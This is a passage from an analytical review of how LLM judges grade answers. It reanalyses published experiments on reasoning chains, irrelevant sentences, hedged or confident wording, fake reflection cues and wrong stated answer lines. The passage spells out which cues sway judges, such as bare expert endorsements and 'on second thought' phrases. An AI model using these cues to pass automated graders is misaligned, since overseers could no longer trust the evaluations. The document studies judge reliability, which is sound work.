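Tu and colleagues report neither quantity, but their table contains what is needed. They define "overconfidence" as the proportion of incorrect answers that the judge accepts and "conservativeness" as the proportion of correct answers that it rejects. The printed figures are shares of all answers, however. For Qwen3-8B without the chain, overconfidence is 38.2%, conservativeness 3.6% and agreement 58.2%, which add up to 100%. The false acceptance rate is therefore 38.2 / 76.8, or 50%, and the judge accepts (23.2 − 3.6) / 23.2, or 84%, of the right answers. So

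*d′* = *z*(0.845) − *z*(0.497) = 1.01 − (−0.01) = 1.02.

With the chain, the two rates are 86% and 96%, and *d′* = 1.72 − 1.07 = 0.65. The next table shows the same calculation for five of the ten judges, with each cell giving the value without the chain and then with it. We calculated the acceptance rates, *d′* and *c* from the published percentages.

| Judge | Accepts right answers | Accepts wrong answers | Agreement with the truth | *d′* | *c* |
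|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 84% → 96% | 50% → 86% | 58.2% → 33.2% | 1.02 → 0.65 | −0.50 → −1.39 |
| GLM4-Z1-32B | 75% → 85% | 19% → 57% | 79.4% → 52.8% | 1.54 → 0.87 | 0.10 → −0.61 |
| GPT-4o | 89% → 83% | 30% → 29% | 74.0% → 74.0% | 1.73 → 1.51 | −0.35 → −0.19 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 91% → 75% | 45% → 23% | 63.4% → 76.2% | 1.49 → 1.40 | −0.62 → 0.03 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91% → 56% | 29% → 8% | 75.8% → 84.0% | 1.88 → 1.59 | −0.37 → 0.64 |

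With the chain, Claude's agreement improved but its estimated sensitivity did not. It wrongly accepted 29 answers instead of 110, but it also rejected 51 of the 116 right answers instead of 11. Agreement rose only because wrong answers are so common here. If half the answers had been right and Claude had accepted right and wrong ones at the rates observed here, seeing the chain would have lowered its agreement from 81% to 74%. Under the equal-variance assumption, Claude could have reached about 87% agreement without seeing any chains by raising its criterion to 0.64.

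The estimates of *d′* are imprecise because they depend heavily on a few right answers. Qwen3-8B rejected 18 right answers without the chain and 5 with it. *d′* fell by 0.37 for Qwen3-8B and 0.29 for Claude, with 95% margins of error of about 0.53 and 0.45 if we treat the two conditions as separate samples. The true margins are probably somewhat narrower, since each judge saw the same answers twice, but either fall could still be due to chance. The shifts in the criterion, −0.89 ± 0.26 for Qwen3-8B and +1.02 ± 0.23 for Claude, are much larger than their margins.

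Estimated *d′* falls for all ten judges, but these results aren't independent because the judges all saw the same 116 right answers. GLM4-Z1-32B shows the clearest fall, 0.67 with a margin of 0.42. For this set of answers, there is strong evidence that the chains moved the judges' criteria, in opposite directions for weak and strong judges, and no sign that the chains made any judge better at telling right from wrong.

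### A dispute about acceptance rates

Psychologists have argued over the same distinction in the syllogism experiments of Evans and colleagues, where validity affected acceptance more when the conclusion was unbelievable. For about 30 years, researchers took this kind of interaction to mean that people reason more accurately about unbelievable conclusions. Rotello, Heit and Dubé (2014) argue in *When more data steer us wrong* that it may not mean this.

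Their argument is that comparing *H* − *F* between conditions assumes that an evaluator who becomes more lenient, but no better or worse at telling valid arguments from invalid ones, will accept equally many more of each. On a graph of *H* against *F*, such an evaluator would move along a straight line. But when researchers trace the whole path from strict to lenient by asking people how confident they are, the path, called a receiver operating characteristic (ROC), is usually curved. A shift in the criterion then changes *H* − *F* even though sensitivity stays the same.

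In an experiment the same three researchers published in 2010, people accepted 86% of valid and 61% of invalid arguments with believable conclusions, a gap of 25 points. With unbelievable conclusions the rates were 68% and 32%, a gap of 36 points. The interaction was statistically significant, but Rotello and colleagues show that a single curve passes through both pairs of rates. On their reading, a believable conclusion made people more willing to say "valid" and had no effect on how well they reasoned. They add that a larger sample doesn't help, because it only makes the misleading difference more likely to reach significance. Trippas, Kellen and colleagues (2018) write in *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* that the 2010 result called into question all theoretical accounts of belief bias.

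Critics reanalysed the data and argued that the path is straight when people give plain "valid" or "invalid" verdicts, and that belief bias is more than a shift in the criterion. Later results are mixed. In *Using forced choice to test belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (2014), participants saw two syllogisms at once and chose which was valid, so a general readiness to say "valid" could not help them choose. The first two experiments found no belief bias. But in *The Neural Correlates of Belief Bias*, Rotello and Heit (2014) acknowledge work in which believability also affected accuracy under some conditions, such as complex syllogisms and unlimited time.

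Trippas, Verde and Handley (2015) defend signal detection theory (SDT) in *Alleviating the concerns with the SDT approach to reasoning*, but they concede that an SDT model can't distinguish a lower criterion from an equal increase in the apparent strength of every argument. The same limit applies to LLM judges. Calling Qwen3-8B "more lenient" when it sees a chain describes only its verdicts, because it may require less evidence or the chain may make every answer look better supported.

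The dispute also shows that *d′* can mislead too. Rotello and Heit report an experiment in which two groups judged the same abstract problems, half of them valid. Researchers told one group that 85% were valid and the other that 15% were, which should have moved only the criterion. The first group accepted 79% of the valid arguments and 67% of the invalid ones, and the second accepted 55% and 31%. By the equal-variance formula, *d′* is 0.37 for the lenient group and 0.62 for the strict one (our calculation). Such a difference would arise if the evidence for valid arguments varied more than the evidence for invalid ones.

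Qwen3-8B's *d′* may have fallen for the same reason, since that model also became more lenient. Claude's drop is harder to explain this way because Claude became stricter, which should have raised its *d′* if its evidence varied in the same pattern. Tu and colleagues' data can't show whether this explanation is right, because the judges gave only binary verdicts, which provide a single point on the curve for each judge in each condition. If the judges had given graded confidence scores, an experimenter could have drawn the whole curve with and without the chain.

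### Chains by DeepSeek-V3.1

One result doesn't depend on any assumption about curves. Tu and colleagues repeated the experiment on Natural Questions and GSM8K, using six judges and DeepSeek-V3.1's answers and reasoning chains. On Natural Questions, where 46.4% of DeepSeek's answers were right, seeing the chains raised the pass rates of all six judges, including the three strong ones. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 88.0% to 51.6%, and Claude's from 90.0% to 55.8%.

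GPT-4o accepted 17% of the wrong answers without the reasoning chain and 87% with it. Claude's acceptance of wrong answers rose from 12% to 63%, while its acceptance of right answers fell from 92% to 78%. Becoming only more lenient or only stricter would have moved both rates in the same direction, so Claude became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Its *d′*, which measures that ability, fell from 2.59 to 0.42, and GPT-4o's fell from 2.50 to 0.68. Both drops are far larger than chance or unequal variances could plausibly explain.

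Tu and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek's chains appear plausible and well structured even when the answer is wrong. That fits the invented model from earlier, whose wrong chains read as well as its right ones. But they did not measure the quality of the chains or rewrite them in a worse style, so this explanation is still a hypothesis. DeepSeek's chains might differ from Qwen3-8B's in how confident they sound, how many true facts they contain, or whether they mention alternative answers like Toyota's 1957.

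On an easy dataset, a judge that becomes more lenient appears more accurate. With the same chains, GPT-4o's agreement on GSM8K rose from 66.4% to 95.0%, but 95.6% of DeepSeek's answers there were right, so a judge that accepted everything would have done slightly better. GPT-4o accepted 16 of the 22 wrong answers with the chain, compared with 5 without it.

### Which verdicts changed

Tu and colleagues also compared the verdicts on each of Qwen3-8B's answers when the judge saw the chain and when it didn't. More than half of the verdicts were the same. On Natural Questions, when Qwen3-8B was the judge, the most common change after adding the chain was from correctly rejecting a wrong answer to accepting it, which happened for 34.0% of all answers. Claude made this change for 0.6% of answers and the opposite change, from accepting a wrong answer to rejecting it, for 16.6%.

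Averages can hide many of these changes in verdict. On GSM8K, Claude changed from accepting to rejecting a right answer in 14% of all cases. Yet its overall rate of wrongly rejecting right answers fell from 32.2% to 27.8% of all cases, so it must have changed from rejecting to accepting a right answer in about 18%. Some of these changes may not be caused by the chain. The models ran at a temperature of 0.6, which adds randomness to the output, so a judge could give different verdicts on identical prompts. Running the answer-only condition twice would show how often that happens.

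A judge might also favour a chain because it wrote the chain itself. To test this, Tu and colleagues had three Qwen3 models answer questions from Natural Questions and immediately judge their own answers. Qwen3-8B accepted 61.4% of its answers. As a separate judge of the same answers, it accepted 61.7% with the chain and 53.7% without it. Qwen3-14B, judging the same answers with the chain, accepted 62.6%. This suggests that the effect doesn't require the judge to know it wrote the chain. The results for Qwen3-32B are less informative because, as a separate judge, it accepted about as many of its own answers without the chain (85.1%) as with it (83.9%). All three models also belong to the same family, so they may share preferences even when they judge each other's answers.

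### How well the pattern holds up

The contrast between weak and strong judges is clearest for Qwen3-8B's answers to factual questions. When Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B answered the Natural Questions, seeing the chain still generally made the weak judges more lenient, but it no longer consistently made the strong judges more selective. GPT-4o's pass rate rose slightly with the chain for both models' answers. Claude's agreement stayed at 77.2% for Qwen3-14B and fell from 73.0% to 70.4% for Qwen3-32B. Without the chain, Claude had already accepted only 14% of Qwen3-14B's answers and 12% of Qwen3-32B's, so it had little room to become stricter.

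The labels "weak" and "strong" also carry over poorly to mathematics. Tu and colleagues built a set from MATH-500 with 70 right and 70 wrong answers, so a judge that accepted or rejected everything would be right only half the time. Qwen3-8B accepted 37 of the wrong answers without the reasoning chain and 59 with it. DeepSeek-V3.1, supposedly a strong judge, accepted 58 without the chain and 61 with it. GPT-4o accepted only 1 without the chain and 6 with it.

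Llama3-8B appears to improve on this set, since with the chain it accepted more of the right answers and slightly fewer of the wrong ones. But without the chain it rejected 14 of the 70 right answers here, while the table for the full set of 500 shows it rejecting only 10 right answers. The two sets of verdicts can't come from the same run, so the improvement needs checking.

Some of the other figures contain errors. In the main table, Claude's pass rate and overconfidence on HotpotQA are identical to Llama3-8B's in both conditions and don't fit the rest of Claude's row. The correct values can't be calculated from the other columns, because Claude's agreement (78.4%) and conservativeness (21.8%) with the chain add up to more than 100% even before counting the wrong answers it accepted. We therefore can't tell from these figures how the chains affected Claude on HotpotQA. Qwen3-8B's accuracy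 on Natural Questions also varies between tables, from 23.2% in the main results to 36.6% for self-judging and 44.8% for the inserted sentences, so pass rates from different tables aren't directly comparable.

### Earlier evidence from pairs of solutions

Stephan and colleagues had already found signs that judges respond to something other than correctness. They showed each judge two solutions to a mathematics problem, both with their reasoning chains, and asked whether both were right, only the first, only the second, or neither. Eight models served as both solvers and judges on GSM8K, MATH and AQUA-RAT, a multiple-choice dataset. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, to allow for a preference for whichever solution came first.

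The four best judges recognised more than 95% of the pairs in which both answers were right, and had the most trouble when both were wrong. That looks like leniency, although the four possible verdicts can't be summarised by a single *d′*. When exactly one answer was right, Llama 3.1 70B, the best judge overall, judged the pair correctly in 78% of cases on GSM8K, 66% on AQUA-RAT and 72% on MATH.

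A judge's accuracy depended heavily on which of the two solvers had written the right answer. It sometimes approached 100% when the better solver was right, but was often below 20% when the weaker solver was right and the better one wrong. Across pairs of solvers, the judges' accuracy was closely related to the gap in the solvers' ability (*r*² above 0.78). Stephan and colleagues infer that judges are biased towards better models, and suggest that these models write more convincingly.

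Another possible explanation is that the judge makes the same mistake as the better solver. Problems that the weaker solver gets right and the better one gets wrong are unusual, and may be misleading in a way that also affects the judge, particularly if the judge is itself a capable model. The judge would then choose the wrong answer regardless of how the solution is written. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter would have to rewrite the weaker model's correct solution in the better model's style, without changing the mathematics, and see whether the verdict changes.

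Stephan and colleagues looked for the influence of style in another way, by training simple classifiers to predict a judge's verdict from either the word frequencies in the two solutions or their sequences of parts of speech, such as a noun followed by a verb. The classifiers correctly predicted between 69% and 76% of verdicts, and the researchers conclude that LLMs "to a large degree, judge independently of the reasoning".

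That conclusion is too strong. If most verdicts are "both right", a classifier can score well by always predicting that, so the 69% to 76% means little without that baseline. Word frequencies also reflect content, such as the problem's subject. If better solvers have a recognisable style, style will predict the verdicts even of a judge that checks every step. Prediction shows that style and verdicts are correlated in this collection of solutions, but the judges might have reached the same verdicts if the style had been different.

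A judge's preference for the better model does little harm when the aim is to rank models. All the large judges consistently chose the better solver's answers more often than the weaker one's, and the small judges did so for over 90% of pairs. The preference is a problem when the judge is used to pick the right answer to a particular question. Using Llama 3.1 70B to pick answers improved on the better solver's own accuracy by an average of only 0.3 percentage points, and using Qwen 2.5 14B improved on it by 0.9. For every judge tested this way, having the judge solve the problem itself and then taking a majority vote of the three answers worked at least as well on average.

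## Does fluency change an LLM judge's verdict when the answer stays the same?

Stephan and colleagues suspected that judges favour better models because those models write more convincingly, but the solutions in their study differed in too many ways to test this. When other researchers kept the answer the same and changed the text around it, irrelevant sentences and hedged wording usually made LLM judges less willing to accept the answer. Phrases such as "wait, let me think" made some judges more likely to favour whatever came next. There is much less evidence that polished or confident wording makes a judge accept an answer it would otherwise reject.

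### Four irrelevant sentences

Tu and colleagues started with Qwen3-8B's answers to 500 items from Natural Questions; 44.8% of the answers were correct. Six judges assessed each answer with and without its reasoning chain. The researchers then added the same four-sentence passage to every chain, either before the first step or after the last. The sentences give the length of the Earth's orbit, the freezing and boiling points of water, the number of bones in an adult skeleton, and the largest ocean and tallest mountain. All four were true in the first version. In later versions, the researchers made one false, by giving the Earth a 100-day orbit, and then falsified more. The judges still had to reply "certain" or "uncertain", and only "certain" counted as a pass.

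| Judge (pass rates, %) | No chain | Intact chain | True passage, start / end | One false sentence, start / end | "All" false, start / end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 63.0 | 91.0 | 61.0 / 86.0 | 58.8 / 82.2 | 47.6 / 76.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 62.8 | 87.4 | 58.0 / 81.6 | 55.0 / 76.6 | 53.2 / 67.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 79.4 | 85.0 | 74.8 / 88.8 | 73.2 / 87.8 | 71.6 / 81.8 |
| Llama3-8B | 74.8 | 97.2 | 92.8 / 95.4 | 95.0 / 96.4 | 95.2 / 95.6 |
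| GPT-4o | 50.6 | 48.6 | 18.4 / 39.2 | 13.4 / 35.8 | 23.4 / 36.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.2 | 24.4 | 1.0 / 1.8 | 1.0 / 1.8 | 0.0 / 10.0 |

Adding the true passage at the start lowered Qwen3-8B's pass rate by 30 points and GPT-4o's by about the same amount. The answers and the original steps had not changed, and randomness in the judges' output could not explain drops this large across 500 answers, so the passage itself changed the verdicts. Tu and colleagues conclude that the natural fluency of reasoning is a key factor in misleading judges.

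The edit doesn't fully support that conclusion, because the added passage makes a chain less coherent without changing the wording of its steps. The experiment shows that most of these judges penalise obviously irrelevant text, but it doesn't show that fluent prose had persuaded them before. Testing that would require making the wording of the steps themselves clumsy.

The pass rates without a chain suggest that the judges reacted in two ways. For the three Qwen judges, the passage at the start brought the pass rate back to slightly below its level without a chain (61.0% against 63.0% for Qwen3-8B). These judges may have judged the answer alone, although their verdicts on individual answers could still differ from those they gave without a chain. The pass rates of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 fell far below their levels without a chain, so the damaged chain counted against the answer.

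### Which answers lost their pass?

Tu and colleagues don't report these pass rates separately for right and wrong answers. A lower pass rate could therefore mean that a judge caught more errors or that it rejected more right answers.

DeepSeek-V3.1 accepted only five of the 500 answers (1.0%), although 224 were right. It therefore rejected at least 219 of the 224 right answers, or 98%. Its verdicts were correct between 54.2% and 56.2% of the time, about the same as the 55.2% that a judge would get by rejecting everything. GPT-4o accepted 92 answers with the passage at the start, so it rejected at least 132 right ones, or 59%.

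Qwen3-8B accepted 305 answers after the irrelevant passage was inserted, which is compatible with any agreement between 5.8% and 83.8%. Neither extreme is plausible, but we can't tell from the pass rate alone whether the passage made this judge more or less accurate.

Despite its 1.0%, DeepSeek may still have rated many of the answers as probably right, because the judges had to say "uncertain" whenever they weren't sure.

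### False sentences and their position

Making one of the four sentences false had little further effect. Qwen3-8B's pass rate fell from 61.0% to 58.8% with the passage at the start, well within a margin of error of about 6 points. GPT-4o's fell from 18.4% to 13.4%. Adding more false sentences didn't lower the pass rate steadily. GPT-4o's rate was 8.6% with two false sentences, 7.8% in the version labelled as having three, and 23.4% in the version labelled as entirely false.

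Those last two labels may be swapped. In the texts Tu and colleagues print, "wrong 3" contains four false claims, including that the Pacific is the smallest ocean. "Wrong all" contains only three, because it correctly calls the Pacific the largest. Switching the labels doesn't produce a steady decline. Tu and colleagues suggest that the type or quality of the errors may matter as well as their number. None of the false sentences supported a reasoning step, so the effect of a false premise remains untested.

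The passage usually reduced acceptance more at the start of the chain than at the end. Tu and colleagues compare this to a person who distrusts everything after an early error, but the true passage showed the same pattern, so an irrelevant opening seems to be enough even without an error. There were exceptions. DeepSeek-V3.1 rejected almost every answer wherever the true passage appeared, and Qwen3-32B accepted slightly more answers with the passage at the end than with the intact chain. Llama3-8B accepted over 90% of the answers whenever it saw a chain, with or without the passage.

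A different experiment does separate the two kinds of answer. In *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025) had five models judge pairs of responses in which people had already labelled one as better. They added an irrelevant sentence to the better response or the worse one. On one dataset, Emerton-DPO, average accuracy was 75% without the sentence, 57% with it in the better response and 84% with it in the worse one. The irrelevant text counted against whichever response contained it, so Tu and colleagues' passage likely also led judges to reject some right answers.

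The effect nearly disappeared on multiple-choice questions in mathematics, chemistry, history and psychology, where average accuracy changed by no more than 3 points. But GPT-4o's stable accuracy in chemistry looks more like guessing than resistance to distraction. It kept the same choice on only about 40% of these ten-option questions, and its accuracy was about 30% throughout.

### Hedges and confident words

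Tone is easier to vary than relevance, because an experimenter can add a few words without changing the claim. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024), an early study of this kind, mainly tests short answers to 2,000 factual questions, written by GPT-4 and by New Bing, Microsoft's chatbot. GPT-4o rewrote each answer to include either a confident phrase, such as "I am confident that", or a hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but". The researchers took these from the 20 phrases of each type that language models used most often, and human annotators checked the rewritten answers. The study can therefore compare confident, hedged and neutral versions of both right and wrong answers.

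Each judge also saw a reference answer, so it only had to compare the two. These are the results for GPT-4's answers, with false acceptance rates that we calculated from the published accuracy on wrong answers:

| Judge | Right answers accepted: confident / neutral / hedged | Wrong answers accepted: confident / neutral / hedged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 90.1% / 95.0% / 47.8% | 38.4% / 53.2% / 12.8% |
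| Llama 3 70B | 94.4% / 94.8% / 91.8% | 26.3% / 32.1% / 23.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 77.9% / 82.6% / 77.4% | 8.9% / 14.7% / 10.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% / 86.5% / 88.5% | 8.6% / 8.3% / 11.5% |
| GPT-4o | 91.2% / 92.7% / 73.7% | 16.7% / 17.9% / 11.4% |

Hedging made four of the five judges stricter with both right and wrong answers. Under the equal-variance formulas from the previous section, GPT-4o's criterion rose from −0.27 to 0.29 and its *d′* fell from 2.37 to 1.84. The fall in *d′* has a margin of error of about 0.38, so hedging probably also made GPT-4o somewhat worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Llama 3 8B's criterion rose much more, from −0.86 to 0.60. GPT-4 Turbo instead accepted slightly more answers of both kinds when they were hedged.

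Adding confident phrases did not make judges more likely to accept an answer, and most accepted confident answers slightly less often than neutral ones. However, the confident answers were edited and the neutral ones were not, so the editing itself could have affected the verdicts. The same problem may affect Park and colleagues' neutral chains. Confident and hedged answers were both edited, and GPT-4o accepted 91.2% of the correct confident answers and 73.7% of the correct hedged ones.

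A few of the hedges could justify a rejection. For example, a strict grader might treat an answer with the added phrase "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but" as a refusal. People who graded a sample of the same material didn't seem to read it that way, since their accuracy was 87.3% for confident and neutral answers and 87.0% for hedged ones. The effect of hedging also depended on which model wrote the answers. Hedging lowered GPT-4o's acceptance of New Bing's right answers by 6.6 points, about a third of the drop for GPT-4's right answers.

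In a second test, judges chose between a right and a wrong response to an instruction, without a reference answer. Llama 3 8B chose correctly 89.4% of the time when the right response sounded confident and the wrong one hedged, but 52.2% of the time when the tones were reversed. GPT-4o's figures were 94.8% and 90.3%. Both judges were about as accurate when both responses were hedged as when neither was. GPT-4o scored 93.1% with hedges and 93.3% without, and Llama 3 8B scored 78.9% and 77.0%. In this task, hedging made a response look weaker to the judges, which caused errors when only the right response was hedged.

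Adding hedges to a model's responses can reverse its ranking against another model. Llama 3 70B preferred GPT-4o's responses to GPT-3.5 Turbo's in 58.6% of comparisons, but in only 22.8% after the researchers added hedges to GPT-4o's responses. A developer who relied on that judge would discourage a model from expressing uncertainty, even when the uncertainty was justified.

The judge models in these tests are now old, and they graded short answers with no reasoning chain. A hedge in the middle of a chain, such as Qwen3-8B's "Hmm" about the date of Toyota's arrival, may affect the verdict less than one attached to the answer.

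The problem has persisted in a more recent study of summaries. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, call a judge cue-invariant if its ranking *r* depends on the texts *X* but not on an irrelevant cue *C*:

Pr(*r* | *X*, *C*) = Pr(*r* | *X*)

They require the same of the judge's explanation, and report that signs of confidence and verbosity changed both rankings and explanations, even when the summaries were identical. A hedge can't justify ranking one of two identical summaries higher, though it may be weak evidence of an error when answers differ.

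### Imitations of second thoughts

Reasoning models, which are trained to write a long chain before answering, often reconsider partway through with words such as "wait". Wang, Lou and colleagues tested whether this affects the models' verdicts as judges. They had noticed that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, favoured the second of two responses. On Emerton-DPO, it chose the better response 85% of the time when that response came second and 60% when it came first. The gap was larger for DeepSeek-V3, which wasn't built for extended reasoning, at 93% and 39% respectively. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 favoured the first response.

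The researchers suspected that the DeepSeek models treated earlier text as reasoning and later text as the conclusion. They put "wait, wait, wait... let me think about it" between the two responses and report that this increased the preference for the second. They call the effect superficial reflection bias. DeepSeek-V3 also shows this bias, so the habit of reasoning at length can't be the whole cause, and the researchers attribute the bias to training data that the DeepSeek models share.

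A follow-up paper, *Towards Evaluating Fake Reasoning Bias in Language Models* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025), tests 17 models with three short cues: "wait wait", "Let me think" and "However, on the second thought". Accuracy fell by 10% to 15% in the most vulnerable cases on preference data, and usually by 2% to 9% on factual questions. On preference data, the accuracy of OpenAI's reasoning model o1 fell from 79% to 65%.

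In this part of the follow-up, the wrong option always came second, so a drop in accuracy could mean either that the cue pushed judges towards the second option or that it only made them more erratic. Placing the right option second in half the pairs would distinguish these explanations, because a push towards the second option would raise accuracy in those pairs. The earlier study compared both positions, which is a better design in this respect, but it reports the effect of the phrase only for DeepSeek models.

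The cues also differ in meaning. "Let me think" favors neither option, but English speakers use "on second thought" to withdraw a statement and replace it with another. A judge that switches to the second option after reading "on second thought" may be following the phrase's meaning. It should still ignore the phrase, which has no bearing on whether Paris or London is the capital of France, but its mistake would be accepting an unsupported correction rather than being swayed by a thoughtful tone.

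Wang, Tang and colleagues also tried longer imitations, which they placed after both options and which always supported the wrong one. This time they randomised the order of the options. The shortest kind is a bare endorsement of the wrong option, such as a claim that most experts agree with it. A second kind is a flawed argument in several steps, and a third is written as if the writer had changed their mind after reflection. The bare endorsement had the largest effect. On preference data, reasoning models kept their original verdict in 40% of cases after the endorsement and in 60% after the fake reflection.

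That order fits poorly with the claim that judges reward the appearance of reasoning, because the text that looked least like reasoning misled them most. A judge that defers to "most experts" is responding to a false report about other people's opinions. The researchers suggest that pretended reflection had a milder effect because its self-checks may weaken the misleading message.

Experiments with altered reasoning in early 2026 have raised similar concerns about judges that decide whether a software agent has completed its task.

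### Do judges that reason resist better?

Wang, Tang and colleagues found that standard models kept their verdicts about 10% more often than reasoning models when they met the short cues. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Model Is Superior LLM-Judge, Yet Suffers from Biases*, reached a mixed verdict with four pairs of related models, each with one reasoning and one standard model. The reasoning models were usually the more accurate judges. They also did better in all four pairs on LLMBar, a test in which one response clearly departs from the instruction. But all four did worse on BiasBench, which tests for several biases, including preferences for longer or more concrete responses:

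| Standard / reasoning model | BiasBench | LLMBar |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 / DeepSeek-R1 | 81.25 / 65.00 | 76.49 / 79.00 |
| Qwen2.5-32B / QwQ-32B | 82.50 / 67.50 | 67.71 / 79.31 |
| Qwen3-30B, standard / thinking | 81.25 / 77.50 | 59.25 / 83.07 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B, standard / thinking | 80.00 / 75.00 | 64.55 / 77.55 |

Huang and colleagues think that reasoning judges work through a list of criteria, so they can overrate a response designed to score well on those criteria. The evidence is weaker for the newer models. The BiasBench scores are all multiples of 1.25 points, which suggests that it has 80 items. If so, the two Qwen3 pairs differ by only three and four items, while the two older pairs differ by 13 and 12.

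*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) found the opposite. A model's verdicts were more consistent in thinking mode under every bias tested, including a bias towards longer responses. Part of the conflict may come from the difference between consistency and accuracy, since a judge that always prefers the longer response is perfectly consistent but often wrong. That difference can't explain the conflict with Wang, Tang and colleagues, who also measured consistency, but their use of different models and cues might. They also found that GPT-5 was among the most robust of their 17 models, so a general rule about reasoning models may not hold as developers change how they train them.

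### A preference for explicit structure

Most of these edits make a response worse or add something meaningless to it, but the 2026 paper *Who Prefers Structured Reasoning?* compares two ways of producing an analysis that someone might use. Both used a language model to analyse a collection of documents on machine learning, hand surgery or defence policy, 758 documents in all. One used a single prompt, and the other used a pipeline of structured prompts with instructions to uncover assumptions, look for what was missing, find patterns and challenge the model's own conclusions.

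Claude Opus 4.6 judges scored the pipeline's output 15.6% to 32.0% higher, depending on the field. GPT-5.2 judges also preferred it, by 9.4% to 25.3%, as did GLM-5 judges, by 7.6% to 26.9%. When judges from two model families compared the outputs without any scoring criteria, they chose the pipeline's 96.2% of the time, so the criteria didn't create the preference.

Four domain experts, who didn't know which output was which, disagreed about which was better. Two preferred the single-prompt version because it was more concrete and more careful with facts. One preferred the pipeline for its depth of inference, and one saw no meaningful difference. The AI judges gave the pipeline its highest marks for making assumptions explicit, but the experts who preferred the single-prompt version thought those assumptions were obvious to anyone in the field.

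Four experts are too few to estimate what share of experts prefer the pipeline. If one of the four does, the true share could be anywhere from about 1% to 81%. But four are enough to show that experts are very unlikely to prefer it almost unanimously, as the judges do. If each expert had a 96.2% chance of preferring the pipeline, the chance that at most one of the four would prefer it is about 1 in 5,000.

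The paper attributes the split to AI judges preferring explicit structure, while practitioners want information they don't already have. But the two outputs differed in content as well as form. A judge without an expert's background could reward the stated assumptions for being informative, regardless of how they were presented. To isolate the effect of structure, an experimenter could rewrite the pipeline's findings as plain paragraphs, without the labelled assumptions and challenges, and have the same judges compare the two versions.

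## Do models follow the argument or the stated conclusion?

The edits in the previous section changed only the text around an answer. A chain states its conclusion, usually in the last line, and a model could accept that line without following the steps. Garcia tested whether models do this with the factorial design described earlier, in which a model reads a chain and then gives its own answer.

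### Four combinations of steps and answer line

The table gives each model's accuracy in the four conditions, with 300 problems per condition for Qwen 2.5-3B and 150 for Qwen3-8B. In the names, 3B and 8B mean 3 billion and 8 billion parameters. We calculated the differences.

| | Right answer line | Wrong answer line | Effect of the answer line |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen 2.5-3B, correct steps** | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
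| **Qwen 2.5-3B, corrupted steps** | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.93 |
| Effect of the steps | 0.05 | 0.38 | |
| **Qwen3-8B, correct steps** | 1.000 | 0.353 | 0.647 |
| **Qwen3-8B, corrupted steps** | 0.987 | 0.047 | 0.940 |
| Effect of the steps | 0.013 | 0.306 | |

Both models used the steps and the answer line, but relied far more on the answer line. The main effect of the answer line was about 77 percentage points for the smaller model and 79 for the larger one, compared with about 22 and 16 points for the steps. The models were right at least 95% of the time when a correct answer line followed corrupted steps, but at most 40% of the time when a wrong answer line followed correct steps.

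The averages don't show how much the effect of correct steps depends on the answer line. Correct steps add only 1 to 5 points when the answer line is right but 31 to 38 points when it is wrong, an interaction of 33 points for the smaller model and 29 for the larger one. Garcia concludes that corrupting the reasoning matters far less than changing the answer line and puts its effect at 1 to 5 points, but that figure comes only from chains with a right answer line. An evaluator looking for errors is more concerned with chains whose answer is wrong, where the steps made a substantial difference.

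Correct steps also reduced the share of wrong answer lines that Qwen 2.5-3B repeated, from 95% to 56%. For Qwen3-8B the share fell from 92% to 65%.

Part of the interaction comes from the ceiling at 100%. Converting to odds helped with the syllogisms, but it doesn't help here because the odds for a rate of 100% are infinite.

### Larger models and contradictory answers

Garcia ran the full factorial on only these two models, but gave several others correct steps with a wrong answer line. Some runs used the standard line and others a stronger version.

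| Model | Wrong answer line | Gave the right answer | Repeated the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-7B | Standard | 41% | 59% |
| Qwen 2.5-14B | Standard | 93% | 6% |
| Qwen 2.5-32B | Standard | 94% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | Standard | 2% | 98% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | Standard | 39% | 30% |
| Qwen3-8B | Stronger | 27% | 73% |
| Qwen3-14B | Stronger | 52% | 48% |

Within the Qwen 2.5 family, the answer line's influence almost disappears between 7B and 14B. Size doesn't explain everything, since of the other two 14B models, Qwen3-14B repeated the stronger line about half the time and Phi-4 repeated the standard line in 30% of cases. Phi-4 gave some third answer in another 31%, so a contradiction can apparently confuse a model even when it doesn't copy the wrong number. The wording of the line also matters, since Qwen 2.5-7B never gave the right answer when the wrong line was stronger.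 The 32B evidence comes from one model tested on 100 problems with the standard line.

That model took its answers from the steps rather than the answer line. It could not solve 70 of the 100 problems from the question alone, but it answered 93% of those 70 correctly after reading correct steps and a wrong answer line. But it may have copied the number from the last calculation without following the steps before it.

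Smaller models can also use the steps when nothing contradicts them. On a set of 200 problems, Qwen 2.5-3B scored 6% with the question alone and 58% with a chain that had no answer line. After Garcia added a strongly worded wrong answer, the model repeated that answer 87% of the time. In another test, it read back 147 correct solutions it had written, each with a wrong last line, and repeated the wrong answer in 69% of cases, so it wasn't simply deferring to another author.

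The position of the wrong answer also affects how often a model repeats it. Qwen 2.5-7B did so in 59% of cases when the answer came at the end of the chain, but in only 2% when Garcia moved it to a heading above the question.

### Giving an answer is not grading one

These models had to supply an answer and weren't asked whether the chain's answer was right, so they may have treated the chain as their own draft and repeated its last line. Garcia considers three explanations of this kind: models learn in training to treat a stated final answer as authoritative, they complete a familiar format, or they give more weight to recent text. Instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests, can't be the main cause, because a version of Qwen 2.5-7B without it repeated the wrong answer in 90% of cases, compared with 59% for the tuned version.

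If a solution's steps give 696 but its last line gives 697, a model asked for the answer may repeat 697. The same model, asked to grade the solution, may notice the mismatch and reject it. The rate at which a model repeats wrong answers therefore can't be used as its false acceptance rate.

### Right answers with flawed reasoning
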